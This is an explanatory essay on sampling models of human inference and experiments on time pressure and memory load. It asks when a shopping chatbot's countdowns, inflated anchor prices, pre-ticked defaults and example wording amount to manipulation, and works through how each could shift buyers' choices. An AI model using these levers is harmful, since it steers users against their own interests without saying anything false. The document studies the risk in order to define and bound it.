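# How time pressure and cognitive load change human inference, and when an AI system's use of them is manipulation

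## What an inference budget is

An inference budget is the amount of thinking a person does before answering a question or making a choice. Its unit is either a mental sample, meaning one possibility that comes to mind, or a small correction to a first guess. The idea belongs to a family of theories in cognitive science according to which people reason roughly as probability theory recommends but take only a few steps. If these theories are right, hurry or distraction can change a person's judgment without changing the information they have.

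A retailer's shopping chatbot might tell a user that the offer on a blender ends in two minutes. The deadline is real, and the chatbot says nothing false about the blender. But a user who would have declined after thinking for fifteen minutes may buy it.

### Prior, evidence and posterior

Suppose the user cares only about whether the blender will last. From experience with cheap appliances, she believes that 60 in 100 such blenders last and 40 fail early. These are her prior degrees of belief. Then she reads a customer's complaint about a burning smell. Say that 20% of sound blenders and 70% of faulty ones draw a complaint like this. Then 12 of the 60 sound blenders and 28 of the 40 faulty ones would have drawn one. That makes 40 blenders with such a complaint, of which 28, or 70%, are faulty.

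Bayes' rule generalizes this calculation. It weights each hypothesis by its prior and by how strongly the hypothesis predicts the evidence, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The resulting degrees of belief are the posterior, here 70% for an early failure and 30% for a blender that lasts. If she only wants a blender that will probably last, she should leave this one.

Anyone can do this calculation by hand with two hypotheses. But the work grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, and that number rises quickly as problems get larger. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples: six variables can be causally arranged in more than three million ways, and ten objects can be sorted into groups in more than 100,000 ways. Nobody considers three million hypotheses before making an everyday purchase, and even statisticians with computers seldom try to.

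### Drawing samples

Statisticians sample instead. A sample is one hypothesis, drawn with a chance that ideally equals its posterior probability. In the blender case, a sample might be a brief mental picture of next year's kitchen, and the blender is broken in 70 of 100 such pictures. Someone who imagined a few hundred could estimate the posterior from the share in which the blender is broken, but someone who imagines only one acts on whatever it shows. If 100 shoppers had the same evidence and the same posterior, all of them would decline if they reasoned exactly, but about 30 would buy if each drew one sample.

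In the simplest version, each sample is drawn independently of the others. In Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), each sample instead depends on the one before. The reasoner starts from some hypothesis, thinks of a similar one, and compares the two. If the new one is more probable, she moves to it. If it is less probable, she moves only sometimes, and more rarely the less probable it is by comparison. She then repeats the step from wherever she now stands. Each step is easy because she compares only two hypotheses and never has to sum over all of them. But neighbouring samples resemble each other, so a long chain may carry no more information than a handful of independent draws, and a short chain stays close to its starting point, which is the anchor. If the shopper first thinks of the crossed-out "original" price, a short chain of adjustments will leave her estimate of a fair price near it.

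Researchers have not settled whether people use independent sampling, MCMC or neither. *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations* (2017) describes these as the two earlier proposals and looks for another, because it takes mental representations to be patchy, with wide gaps between clusters of likely hypotheses. The effect of cutting the budget depends on the procedure. Too few independent samples make a judgment erratic, while an MCMC chain that stops too soon also leaves it biased towards the anchor.

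A person may also draw no samples at all and end up with a default, such as a habit, the option a website has already ticked, or the middle of a rating scale. Defaults are easy to confuse with anchors because both influence hurried judgments, but an anchor is where a person's thinking starts, whereas a default is the result when they don't think.

Thomas Icard (2014) points out in *The Algorithmic Mind*, a dissertation on bounded reasoning, that sampling can also yield a reasonable answer at any moment and tends to improve with more time. A shopper who reasons by sampling therefore still has an answer when a countdown ends, but it is rougher than the one she would have reached with more time.

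### Why stopping early can be sensible

Some evidence suggests that people rely on very few samples. Vul and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified new ones. Their average answers agreed almost perfectly with a Bayesian model that weighs every possible sorting rule, but individual participants' answers did not. Each participant seemed to have adopted one or a few rules and applied them throughout, and more participants adopted the more probable rules. Predictions of everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes, show a similar pattern. The median guess is close to the Bayesian answer, but individual guesses vary about as widely as the posterior distribution.

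Mozer and colleagues argued in 2008 that such people are not Bayesian in any interesting sense. They would have accepted sampling as a version of the Bayesian account if the data had called for 20 samples per person, but they thought it a different theory if each person took only two. Vul and colleagues reply that this objection ignores the time it takes to draw a sample. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, each choice takes one second to carry out, and each correct answer earns a dollar. Guessing at random between two options earns about $50. If drawing a sample also takes a second, taking one sample per choice leaves time for only 50 choices. Even perfect accuracy would then earn no more than $50, so the best number of samples in this case is zero.

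The best number of samples rises slowly as each sample takes less time to draw. In a two-way choice where a mistake loses as much as a correct answer gains, one sample is best as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample, because the first sample brings most of the gain in accuracy. Vul and colleagues think a ratio near ten is realistic for laboratory tasks, but acknowledge that this is speculation. Further samples help most when the better answer has a probability of about 70%, as in the blender example, where exact reasoning is right 70 times in 100 and a single sample is right 58 times.

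This calculation describes what people should do. To test whether they do it, Vul and colleagues reanalyzed 25 published studies in which participants repeatedly predicted which of several outcomes would come next. They used the participants' choices to estimate how many samples people took for each decision, and found that the estimate rose with the money at stake (a correlation of 0.61). This is consistent with people thinking longer when more is at stake. But the studies differed in many other ways, and none varied how much people thought while holding everything else fixed.

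The general idea is called resource-rationality. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) defines a way of deciding as resource-rational if it yields the best results after subtracting the time and mental effort it uses. Thinking should stop when more of it would gain less than the time and effort are worth, because time spent on one decision leaves less for the next. People need not work out this trade-off each time, because Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have mostly settled it already.

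Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how closely people match the ideal. They report that in simple perceptual tasks people gather more information before deciding than would maximise their earnings, which runs against the usual picture of humans as hasty. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that a useful method for building models keeps turning into the claim that people are resource-rational, and argues that the two should be kept separate. Icard objects that *One and Done?* finds the best number of samples for an agent that can only sample, which does not show that sampling is the best procedure, since a quite different one might do better.

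The argument also has limits, which its inventors acknowledge. It concerns the total earned over many decisions of similar size, and it fails when a rare outcome is disastrous. Their example is Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. A player who imagines three spins before pulling the trigger has a 58% chance of never imagining the bullet.

For the shopping assistant, the source of the time pressure matters more. In these calculations, a person who thinks for another second gives up whatever else they could have done with it. In the blender case, the pressure comes from the retailer, who sets the time limit. Buying on one sample may be the best the shopper can do in two minutes, but she may still be worse off than with no time limit.

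### Hurry, distraction and new evidence

Time pressure is a deadline or a penalty for each second of thought. Cognitive load is a second demand on attention or working memory during the judgment, as when the assistant asks the user to compare three delivery plans while she is still deciding about the blender. On the sampling view, either can reduce the number of samples. A deadline ends the sampling, while load slows it down or makes its results harder to hold in mind. A person under load may be able to make up the loss by taking longer, so an experiment that finds no effect of load when participants had all the time they wanted is weak evidence against the sampling view.

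A change in the evidence differs from both because it alters the posterior itself, whereas a smaller budget alters only how closely the person approaches it. Real messages tend to change both the evidence and the budget. "Ends in two minutes" may suggest that the price is unusually low, and it certainly means that waiting forfeits the discount; a perfect reasoner would take both into account. The effect of the smaller budget is the difference that remains between hurried and unhurried people when they have the same information. Load can also change the evidence. If it makes the user forget the complaint about the burning smell, she is reasoning from less evidence as well as with a smaller budget.

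Data from a simple perceptual task can distinguish time spent collecting evidence from time spent sampling from a posterior that no longer changes. In *On the role of time in perceptual decision making*, Lengyel, Popović and colleagues (2015) showed five people a ring of short line segments for between 50 and 600 milliseconds. Each participant then drew a stroke on a tablet, using its angle to estimate the tilt of one segment and its length to show how unsure they were. Errors should shrink with time in both cases, but the correlation between error and reported uncertainty should stay level or fall if people are collecting evidence, and eventually rise if they are sampling, even after errors stop shrinking. In the experiment, errors levelled off at about 133 milliseconds, and the correlation then rose until about 400. The sample was small, one participant knew the purpose of the study, and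 looking at lines for half a second is very different from deciding on a purchase. Still, the result is what we would expect if thinking continues to improve a judgment after people have finished collecting evidence.

### What a model of exact updating leaves out

Classical decision theory does not account for the time and effort that thinking takes. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of its founders, described the problem in 1967, in a passage that Icard quotes: someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", but suspected that the attempt would end in paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who replied to him, thought the problem was entirely general and not specific to π. Later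 work on bounded reasoning starts from the same problem. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) reports an experiment in which people solved combinatorial puzzles with varying amounts of time, and their choices shifted gradually as the time grew shorter. A model that includes limited resources captured these shifts well, while a theory on which people always pick the best option cannot account for them.

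The omission matters when certifying that an AI system treats its users well. A guarantee might require that no message from the shopping assistant be worse than silence for a user who updates exactly. Her choice depends on her prior, her evidence and what she stands to gain or lose, but not on how long she has to think, since she needs no time. She treats the deadline as a fact about the price, finds that the blender is still 70% likely to fail, and declines, so the countdown passes the test. If real shoppers draw one sample each, 30 in 100 of them buy, but the guarantee still holds because it covers only exact updaters. Requiring the assistant to be more truthful would not help either, because it has said nothing untrue. The guarantee needs a variable for the amount of thinking, and that variable needs a value.

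### Estimating a budget from behaviour

The size of a person's inference budget is hard to measure because nobody has observed a person drawing a sample. Researchers observe choices, estimates and response times, then work out how many samples a given model would need to reproduce them, so the answer depends on the model. For the experiments in *One and Done?*, the answer is one or a few. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) models judgments about which numbers belong to the same concept, with hypotheses phrased in ordinary language. Its model needs 50 to 100 samples to match the average of eight people, and the paper infers from this that each person might draw a couple of dozen. The two figures are compatible because the tasks differ, and so does what counts as a sample. In *One and Done?*, a sample is a finished, independent draw from the posterior,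 which a mind using MCMC might take many small steps to produce.

Even within one model, the same behaviour can have different causes. When Vul and colleagues asked people to guess the price of a diamond ring several times, each person's guesses lay much closer together than real prices do. People may have had a small inference budget and reused a few samples, or they may have known only a narrow range of prices. We can't tell which from the guesses alone. Similarly, a shopper who buys the blender within two minutes may have thought too little, or may simply have wanted it.

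Experiments are therefore needed to test whether deadlines and distractions shrink the budget and, if so, how people's judgments change. When an assistant sets the deadline, there is also the moral question of whether shrinking a person's budget is manipulation even if everything the assistant says is true. If it is, researchers need to find out whether an outside observer can detect the reduction and how tightly the resulting harm can be bounded.

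## How fewer samples change a judgment

A person can count her samples as votes, use them to correct a first guess, or turn the tally into a probability. Each use has its own mathematical model. In all three models, a smaller inference budget tends to make judgments worse, but the kind of error differs, and so does who benefits from it. The figures below are derived from the models, not from observations of people.

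### Counting samples as votes

Suppose the shopper draws N independent samples and follows the majority. Let p be the posterior probability that the offer is good. Each sample then favours buying with probability p, and her chance of buying is

P(buy) = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, with the sum running over every k greater than N/2.

Here k is the number of favourable samples, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of N. An odd N rules out ties.

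For the blender, p is 0.3. The shopper has a 30% chance of buying if she draws one sample, 21.6% if she draws three, where she needs at least two favourable ones, and about 9.9% if she draws nine. For a better blender, with p at 0.7, her chance of buying rises from 70% on one sample to 78.4% on three and about 90% on nine.

A countdown therefore helps the seller with the weaker case. Cutting the number of samples from nine to one gains the seller of the bad blender about 20 sales per 100 customers and loses the seller of the good blender about as many. If a shop offers the two blenders equally often, hurrying its customers leaves total sales at 50 per 100 but lowers the share of buyers whose blender lasts from 66% to 58%.

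"Weak" here describes the shopper's evidence, so an excellent blender with a few unlucky reviews also has a weak case, and its seller would gain from a countdown too. The stakes also matter. The majority rule suits choices in which a bad purchase is as bad as missing a bargain. If a bad purchase would be worse, she should demand more, say that at least 80% of her samples favour buying. She would then accept an offer with a p of 0.7 about 38% of the time on ten samples, but 70% of the time on one, because a single favourable sample meets the threshold. A seller can therefore gain from hurrying a buyer who ought to be nearly certain, even when the offer is more likely good than bad.

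Zhu, Sanborn and Chater note in *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020) that the voting model also accounts for probability matching. People who learn that one of two responses is correct on 70% of trials would do best to give that response every time, but few do. Many give each response about as often as it is correct, which is what one sample per trial would produce. However, people who deliberately copied the frequencies they had seen would do the same, so probability matching doesn't prove that anyone counts samples.

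### Adjusting from an anchor

In the voting model, each sample is a perfect draw from the posterior. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, point out that one such draw may take thousands of MCMC steps. Statisticians usually discard the early part of a chain, the "burn-in", because it still depends on the starting point. Lieder and colleagues asked when a person short of time should answer from the burn-in anyway.

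In their model, the chain starts at the anchor, and each step is a possible small change to the estimate, up or down. The bias is the gap between the average estimate and the mean of the posterior. Under mild conditions it shrinks geometrically, so that after i steps

bias ≤ M · rⁱ.

M reflects the initial bias, and r, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the bound that remains after each step.

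Suppose the shopper's evidence supports a fair price of $60 for a blender, but she starts from a crossed-out price of $120, so M is 60. Let r be 0.8, so that each step removes a fifth of the remaining bias. The early steps remove most of the bias, with the first taking off $12 and the tenth only about $1.60.

To find the best stopping point, let c be the cost of a step, measured as the dollars of error she would accept to avoid taking it. If the bias is as large as the bound allows, i steps cost her c · i in effort and M · rⁱ in error. Another step is worth taking as long as it removes more error than it costs. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

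c = M · ln(1/r) · rⁱ,

and solving for i gives the best number of steps:

i* = ln(M · ln(1/r) / c) / ln(1/r).

Putting this back into M · rⁱ leaves a bias of c / ln(1/r).

At a cost of $1 per step, the shopper should take about 11.6 steps (the formula treats steps as continuous). This leaves a bias of about $4.50, so her average estimate of the fair price is about $64.50. If hurry raises the cost to $4 per step, she should take about 5.4 steps, which leaves a bias of about $17.90 and an average estimate of about $78. If the blender is on sale for $70, a typical shopper will therefore think it is a bargain when she is hurried but leave it when she is not. Above about $13.40 per step, even the first step costs more than it gains, so she should accept $120 as the fair price.

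The formula for i* printed in the paper has an extra factor M in front of its second logarithm, apparently a misprint. Taken literally, it gives almost 700 steps at a cost of $1. Lieder and colleagues cannot have meant this, because in their simulations the best number of steps was about ten or fewer over a wide range of time costs, roughly a hundredth of what statisticians usually recommend. Their formula for the remaining bias is correct.

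The remaining bias does not depend on M, because a shopper who can choose how long to think makes up for a more distant anchor by taking more steps. If the shop crosses out $180 instead of $120, she takes about three more steps and ends up with the same bias of $4.50. A strict deadline prevents her from adding steps. If she has time for only five, the bias is about $20 with the $120 anchor and $39 with the $180 anchor, so the shop gains by exaggerating. People may fail to adjust even without a deadline. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) assumes that they settle on a number of steps that works well on average across the problems they usually meet. Someone who does this will not take extra steps for an unusually extreme anchor.

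A biased estimate does not always lead to a bad choice. Lieder and colleagues found that when people predict which of two things will happen, bias hardly affects their accuracy unless it pushes their belief past 50%. Similarly, the crossed-out price changes the shopper's typical choice at a sale price of $70, which lies between her unhurried and hurried estimates. She would buy at $50 and decline at $100 whether or not she was hurried.

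The prediction that hurried people stay closer to an anchor doesn't depend on MCMC in particular. As Lieder notes, diminishing returns are common to methods that improve an answer step by step, including several that involve no sampling. So even if experiments find more anchoring under time pressure, that won't show that people sample.

### Turning samples into a probability

The obvious way to judge how likely an event is would be to report the share of samples in which it happens, but with few samples this gives absurdly extreme answers. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater imagine someone at a village fair who wonders whether a throw will knock a coconut off its stick. If the only throw that comes to mind succeeded, this method gives a probability of 100%.

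Their model, the Bayesian sampler, tempers such answers with a prior belief about probabilities in general. If S of N samples favour the event, the estimate is

(S + b) / (N + 2b).

The person estimates as if they had added b imaginary samples to each side before counting. The number b is the strength of the prior, which is symmetric because it favours neither side. When b is 1, all probabilities are equally credible beforehand, and a single successful throw gives an estimate of two thirds.

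If a person would reach the probability p with unlimited samples, their average estimate from N samples is (N · p + b) / (N + 2b). Suppose a shopper's evidence makes it 90% likely that a parcel will arrive on time. With b at 1, her average estimate is 83% from ten samples and 70% from two. Any single estimate from two samples can take only three values: 75% in 81 cases out of 100, 50% in 18, and 25% in one.

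Psychologists call this pull towards 50% conservatism. Zhu and colleagues resist calling it a bias, because a person who knows that her samples are few is right to hedge. If her prior roughly matches the probabilities she meets in life, hedged estimates are more accurate on average than raw shares. But they can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose a blender has a 30% chance of failing, 10% each from the motor, the blade and the switch. With ten samples per question and b at 1, the average estimates for the three parts add up to 50%, while the average estimate for failure as a whole is 33%. With two samples, the parts add up to 90% and the estimate for the whole is 40%.

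The pull to the middle never changes a choice that depends on whether an event is more likely than not, because the estimate exceeds 50% exactly when more than half of the samples show the event. It can change choices that depend on small probabilities. Suppose a shopper is offered a warranty on a product with a 10% chance of breaking down, and the warranty is worth its price only if that chance is above 20%. With ten samples and b at 1, she buys the warranty if at least two samples show a breakdown, which happens 26% of the time. With two samples, her estimate cannot fall below 25%, so she always buys it. On this model, sellers of protection against unlikely events benefit when customers are hurried.

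But that result depends heavily on b. Zhu and colleagues looked at how often British texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" and at the numbers people attach to them. The prior that best fitted these data had a b of only 0.27. With this b, the average estimate for the parcel falls from 0.88 on ten samples to 0.81 on two, about half the drop in the first calculation. The effect on warranties reverses, and the shopper buys one 26% of the time on ten samples but 19% of the time on two. Predicting how hurry affects insurance sales therefore requires knowing b as well as the number of samples.

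Average judgments do not reveal the number of samples and b separately. An average of 0.83 for the parcel could come from ten samples and a b of 1, or from two samples and a b of 0.2. In a rival model by Costello and Watts, which needs no prior, people report the raw share of samples but misread each sample with probability d, so the average estimate is (1 − 2d) · p + d. This matches the Bayesian sampler whenever d equals b / (N + 2b). In the parcel example with b at 1, cutting the number of samples from ten to two has the same effect on the average as raising the misreading rate from about 8% to 25%. If hurried people give more conservative answers, they may have drawn fewer samples, or they may have drawn just as many and misread more of them.

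The models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In Costello and Watts's model, people derive such a judgment from two noisy counts, whereas in the Bayesian sampler they imagine icy days and count those with frost. Zhu and colleagues report two experiments in which the Bayesian sampler, their own model, better captured the average judgments. Which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on the number of samples assumed.

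### Noise and direction

In the voting model and the Bayesian sampler, nobody chooses which way a hurried person errs. With fewer votes, the shopper is more likely to wrongly buy or wrongly decline a product. With fewer samples behind a probability estimate, high estimates fall and low ones rise. A seller may be able to foresee these errors and profit from them, as the warranty seller does if b is large enough, but the same countdown would cost him money on a different product.

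An anchor gives the error a direction. On Lieder's model, if the bias is as large as the bound allows, the average estimate after t steps is

a · rᵗ + x · (1 − rᵗ),

where a is the anchor and x the correct value. The average error is therefore (a − x) · rᵗ. The anchor determines whether it is positive or negative, and the number of steps determines how much of the original gap remains. Because the two factors multiply, each needs the other. An anchor does little harm to a person with plenty of time, and a deadline creates no average bias in someone who starts from the correct value. If people start from scattered guesses that lie too high as often as too low, and by as much, hurry makes each of them less accurate but their errors cancel out in the average.

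Someone who controls both the anchor and the deadline can therefore push a person's estimate up or down. Suppose the shopper now wants to sell a used bicycle worth $100, and a dealer's chatbot opens with an offer of $40, so the gap is again $60. At a cost of $1 per step, her average estimate of the bicycle's value is $95.50, and at $4 per step it is about $82. Hurry makes her undervalue the bicycle, whereas it made her overvalue the blender, and both errors benefit the other party.

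A default is a simpler way to push errors in one direction. Suppose, for illustration, that a countdown leaves 40% of shoppers with no time to draw any sample, while the rest draw one. If the website has already ticked "buy", 58% of shoppers take the blender with a p of 0.3 (the 40% who drew no sample, plus 30% of the rest). If it has ticked "no thanks", only 18% do, with the same deadline and evidence. For the better blender, with a p of 0.7, the figures are 82% and 42%. A shop that offers both blenders equally often therefore sells 70 in 100 with "buy" ticked and 30 with "no thanks" ticked, whereas the countdown alone left total sales at 50.

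Evidence that an AI system makes its users erratic by hurrying them would show that it harms their judgment, but would not by itself show that it steers them in a particular direction. To predict which way their judgments will shift, an observer has to know where their thinking starts and what happens if they don't think.

### Joining the models

Within a minute, a shopper may start from a crossed-out price, imagine a few outcomes, choose, and then say how sure she is. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) try to explain all of these behaviors with a single process. "Autocorrelated" means that each sample resembles the ones before it, as in MCMC. In their model, a person draws a chain of samples and counts them as votes to make a choice. To make an estimate, she reports the latest sample. To judge a probability, she adjusts the tally with a prior, as in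 the 2020 model.

The model also changes when people stop. Someone who has to choose keeps sampling until one option leads by a set number of votes, and people under time pressure settle for a smaller lead. If the samples were independent, the chance of ending up with "buy" at a required lead of L would be

pᴸ / (pᴸ + (1 − p)ᴸ).

For the bad blender, with its p of 0.3, this probability is 7.3% at a lead of three, 15.5% at a lead of two and 30% at a lead of one, so hurry helps the weak case here too. Waiting for a lead of three takes 6.4 samples on average and produces fewer mistakes than nine fixed votes, because the shopper takes more samples when the votes are close. People pressed for speed should also be less confident in their choices, since a smaller lead is weaker support.

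When samples depend on one another, the starting point can bias a choice as well as an estimate. Suppose, in a simplified chain, that the shopper moves between picturing a blender that works and picturing one that has failed, and that each step preserves 80% of the remaining influence of her first picture. The posterior is still 30% for a blender that lasts. If an advertisement starts her off with a working blender and she decides on whatever she pictures after one step, she buys 86% of the time. After ten steps she buys 38% of the time. If she starts instead from a complaint about a burning smell, she buys 6% of the time after one step and 27% after ten. With enough steps, both starting points lead to 30%, but the fewer steps she takes, the more her choice depends on where she started.

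In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, each sample in a chain carried on average about 17% as much information as an independent sample, so it would take around 60 dependent samples to match ten independent ones.

Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time to find out which errors each part produces. Conservatism disappears without the prior. Replacing the chain with independent samples eliminates anchoring and two effects of naming examples. People judge a category more likely when a description names typical members (subadditivity) and less likely when it names unusual ones (superadditivity). Both effects arise in the model because the named example starts the chain. A typical example starts it among probable cases and an unusual one among improbable cases, so an example in a question can work as an anchor even though it contains no number.

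When people draw few samples, their estimates are pulled towards a middle value, and the wording of a question can also change that value. If someone asks how likely it is that Sunday will be the hottest day of next week, estimates drift towards one half if people think of two possibilities (Sunday or not), and towards one seventh if they think of all seven days. Suppose every day has the same chance, about 14%. If people think of two possibilities and b is 1, the average estimate is 20% with ten samples and 32% with two. If they think of all seven days, and the prior gives each day one imaginary sample, the average estimate is 14% however few samples they draw. Whoever words the question can therefore give the pull a direction it would not otherwise have.

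An anchor can also push estimates away from itself. In an experiment that Zhu and colleagues describe, people first judged whether a number of dots was above or below a comparison value, then estimated the number. The correct answers lay between 21 and 30. A comparison value of 75.5 drew the estimates towards it, as the anchoring model predicts, but a value of 25.5 pushed them away. In the 2023 model, this push comes from the stopping rule. A person who stops only once her samples clearly favour one side of 25.5, and then reuses them for her estimate, will give an estimate some distance from 25.5. Larger samples weaken both effects in the model. So an assistant designed to raise a user's estimate needs an anchor well above the correct value, because one close to it may lower the estimate instead.

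With the 2023 model, Zhu and colleagues aimed to reproduce the direction of many known effects using one set of parameters, rather than fit the size of each effect in each task. They also suggest that Costello and Watts's account of misread samples could be extended in the same way, with dependent samples and a stopping rule, so the combined model's success does not rule out that account. The model assumes that samples arrive at a constant average rate, but nobody knows that rate for a person considering a purchase. We therefore cannot use the model to calculate how many fewer samples a person draws under a two-minute countdown.

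## Experiments on probability judgments under deadlines and memory load

Sampling models predict how judgments change when people have time for fewer samples. Psychologists have tested these predictions by setting deadlines or giving people a second task while they judge how likely something is. The results supported some of the predictions and contradicted others.

### Naming members of a category

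Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, asked people to imagine a game in which a friend looks at a scene and names one object in it, such as a pillow. The player cannot see the scene and must estimate how likely it is to contain certain other objects. One version of the question asked about any object whose name starts with an A. Another listed typical members of this category (an armchair, an apple, an alarm clock) before adding "or any other object starting with an A". A third listed atypical members (an arch, an airplane, artichokes). The correct answer is the same for all three versions, because each covers the whole category.

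In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online answered nine such questions, three of each version, with 20 seconds for each. On average, they gave higher estimates when a question listed typical members than when it listed none (subadditivity), and lower estimates when it listed atypical ones (superadditivity). Typical examples may raise estimates by reminding people of possibilities they would have overlooked, but this doesn't explain the second effect, because mentioning an airplane should then also raise the estimate, if only slightly.

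Dasgupta and colleagues, and later Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, explain both effects with an MCMC chain that starts at the example mentioned in the question. Suppose the friend has named a table, the category is objects starting with a C, and the scene has only one hidden object. If the question mentions a chair, the chain starts at a likely hypothesis. If everything the player thinks of next is a tenth as likely as a chair, she moves on only one time in ten, so she stays with the chair for ten samples on average, and all of them count in favour of the letter C. If the question mentions a cow instead, almost anything she thinks of next is more likely, so she moves on at once. Most objects don't start with a C, so she usually leaves the category, and her next samples count against it. When the question gives no example, the chain starts from a hypothesis drawn from her prior, usually a fairly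 likely one.

Since the influence of the starting point wears off, the model predicts that both effects grow when people have less time.

In simulations of medical diagnosis, the same mechanism reproduced two stranger findings. The model estimated how likely it was that a gastrointestinal disease was causing a patient's fever, nausea and fatigue. Learning that the patient's grandmother had stomach cancer should have raised the estimate slightly, but lowered it instead because the chain started at an improbable disease. In the second finding, listing improbable alternatives to a hypothesis made the hypothesis look more likely. By the same mechanism, a shopping assistant that mentioned a few far-fetched ways for a blender to fail might make failure seem less likely. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, earlier experiments by Windschitl and Chambers suggested that the effect of improbable alternatives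 shrinks when people have more time, and Dougherty and Hunter found the same for subadditivity.

A second experiment, with 180 people, tested whether the effect comes from the examples themselves or from how well they fit the scene. A crosswalk is typical if the friend named a road and atypical if the friend named a sink, and the reverse holds for a coffee maker. Atypical examples again lowered people's estimates, but the same examples did not when they fitted the scene. Typical examples no longer raised the estimates, so superadditivity is the better supported of the two effects, even without time pressure.

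### Fitting the number of samples

Two further experiments added a deadline or a memory load. In one, people had 5 seconds to answer each question and earned more for answering faster. In the other, they saw three digits before each question and had to remember them until they had given their estimate. Dasgupta and colleagues then looked for the number of samples that made their model best match the average estimates.

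| Condition | Participants | Fitted samples | Fitted hidden objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-second limit | 59, fitted together with the 180 from the second experiment | 230 | 6 |
| 5-second limit and a bonus for speed | 62 | 170 | 3 |
| Three digits to remember | 69 | 110 | 2 |

These numbers are much larger than the one or few samples that Vul and colleagues inferred, but Dasgupta and colleagues think that the number of distinct hypotheses is similar in the two cases. For example, a chain that stays with the chair for ten steps has produced ten samples of a single hypothesis.

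The fall from 230 to 110 samples is what we would expect if pressure reduces the inference budget. But the model also includes an assumed number of hidden objects in the scene, and the best-fitting value for that number fell too, from six to three and then to two. This number affects the correct answer. If each hidden object independently has a 15% chance of starting with the right letter, the chance that at least one does is 62% with six objects, 39% with three and 28% with two. A person who imagines fewer objects has therefore changed the problem as well as the effort she puts into it. Dasgupta and colleagues take the lower number as a further sign of pressure, which is plausible, but because both numbers changed, the fits don't isolate the effect of taking fewer samples. They also found the values with a coarse search and give no margin of error for them.

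The groups also differed in other ways. Dasgupta and colleagues ran separate experiments instead of randomly assigning one pool of people to the different conditions. The abstract of an earlier version, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2016), mentions only two experiments, which suggests that the two with pressure came later. Participants in the first experiment averaged 36 years old and received $1 plus a bonus for answering in time. Those with the 5-second limit averaged 26 and received 50 cents plus bonuses for answering in time and for speed. Those with the memory task could earn a bonus for remembering the digits. None of these payments depended on giving a good estimate, so someone in the speed condition could earn the most by answering with hardly any thought.

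A comparison within the 5-second experiment avoids some of these problems. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the answers into a faster and a slower half and kept the number of hidden objects at three, the model needed 150 samples for the fast answers and 190 for the slow ones. Subadditivity was significantly larger in the fast half, but superadditivity was not. With the memory task, superadditivity was significantly larger than in the first experiment, but subadditivity was not. The model predicted that both effects would increase in both comparisons, and two of the four predicted increases were significant.

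One of these two, the comparison between the memory task and the first experiment, is hard to interpret. Its reported t value is 10.38 (t is the size of an effect divided by its standard error). Superadditivity had a t value of about 5 in the first experiment and 7.3 under load. If both figures are right, the difference between these two independent effects cannot have a t value above 7.3. The test may have compared the raw estimates for atypical questions instead, in which case the result would also reflect any general tendency of the second group to give lower numbers.

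Dasgupta and colleagues say their prediction about pressure was only partly confirmed and ask for more experiments. A better test would randomly assign people to different time limits, pay them for accuracy, and separately measure how many hidden objects they have in mind.

### Keeping alternatives in mind

An older theory expects load to inflate probability judgments for a simpler reason. According to HyGene, a model of how people generate and compare hypotheses, someone judges a hypothesis A by weighing its support against that of the alternatives she has in mind:

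p(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the strength of the evidence for A and s(B) is the combined strength for the alternatives. Suppose a regular customer at a diner has ordered pancakes on 10 of 50 mornings, so the correct probability is 20%. If a waiter thinks of four other dishes, which the customer ordered 10, 8, 8 and 4 times, he judges pancakes to have a probability of 10/40, or 25%. If he can keep only the first two of these in mind, his judgment rises to 10/28, or 36%. Distraction thus pushes judgments in a particular direction on this theory, in favour of whatever the question is about.

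Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011) tested the theory with a simulated diner in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*. In their first experiment, 167 people watched what four customers ordered over 50 simulated days, with each customer choosing from a menu of eight dishes. Then, while holding one, four, six or eight letters in memory, participants judged how likely each customer was to order each dish. Every participant made judgments under all four loads.

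A customer's eight probabilities, one for each dish, should add up to 100%, but participants' judgments added up to 262% on average with one letter in memory and 272% with eight. Psychologists call this subadditivity too, because the separately judged parts exceed the whole. The effect of load was statistically significant but small, and most of the error was already present with only one letter to remember. Participants recalled 91% of the letters when there was one but only 67% when there were eight, so some may have limited the effect of load on their judgments by putting less effort into remembering. Load had no significant effect on how well participants ranked the dishes from more to less likely.

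Sprenger and colleagues suspected that remembering letters while making a judgment was too easy, so in a second experiment 73 students judged probabilities while pressing a key for each tone in a series. The analysis left out two dishes that had served as reminders, and the correct probabilities for the other six add up to 88%. The students' judgments for those six added up to 177% when the tones came in a fixed order and 192% when the order was random, which demanded more attention.

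These results agree with the theory, but they don't show that distracted people thought of fewer dishes. As an indirect check, the first experiment had participants fill in the missing letters of a word after each judgment, which should be easier if the word has just come to mind. They completed about 4.3 of eight relevant dishes while remembering one letter and 4.2 while remembering eight, a difference well within chance. People may therefore have thought of the alternatives as usual but been unable to keep them in mind for the comparison. Sprenger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell these explanations apart.

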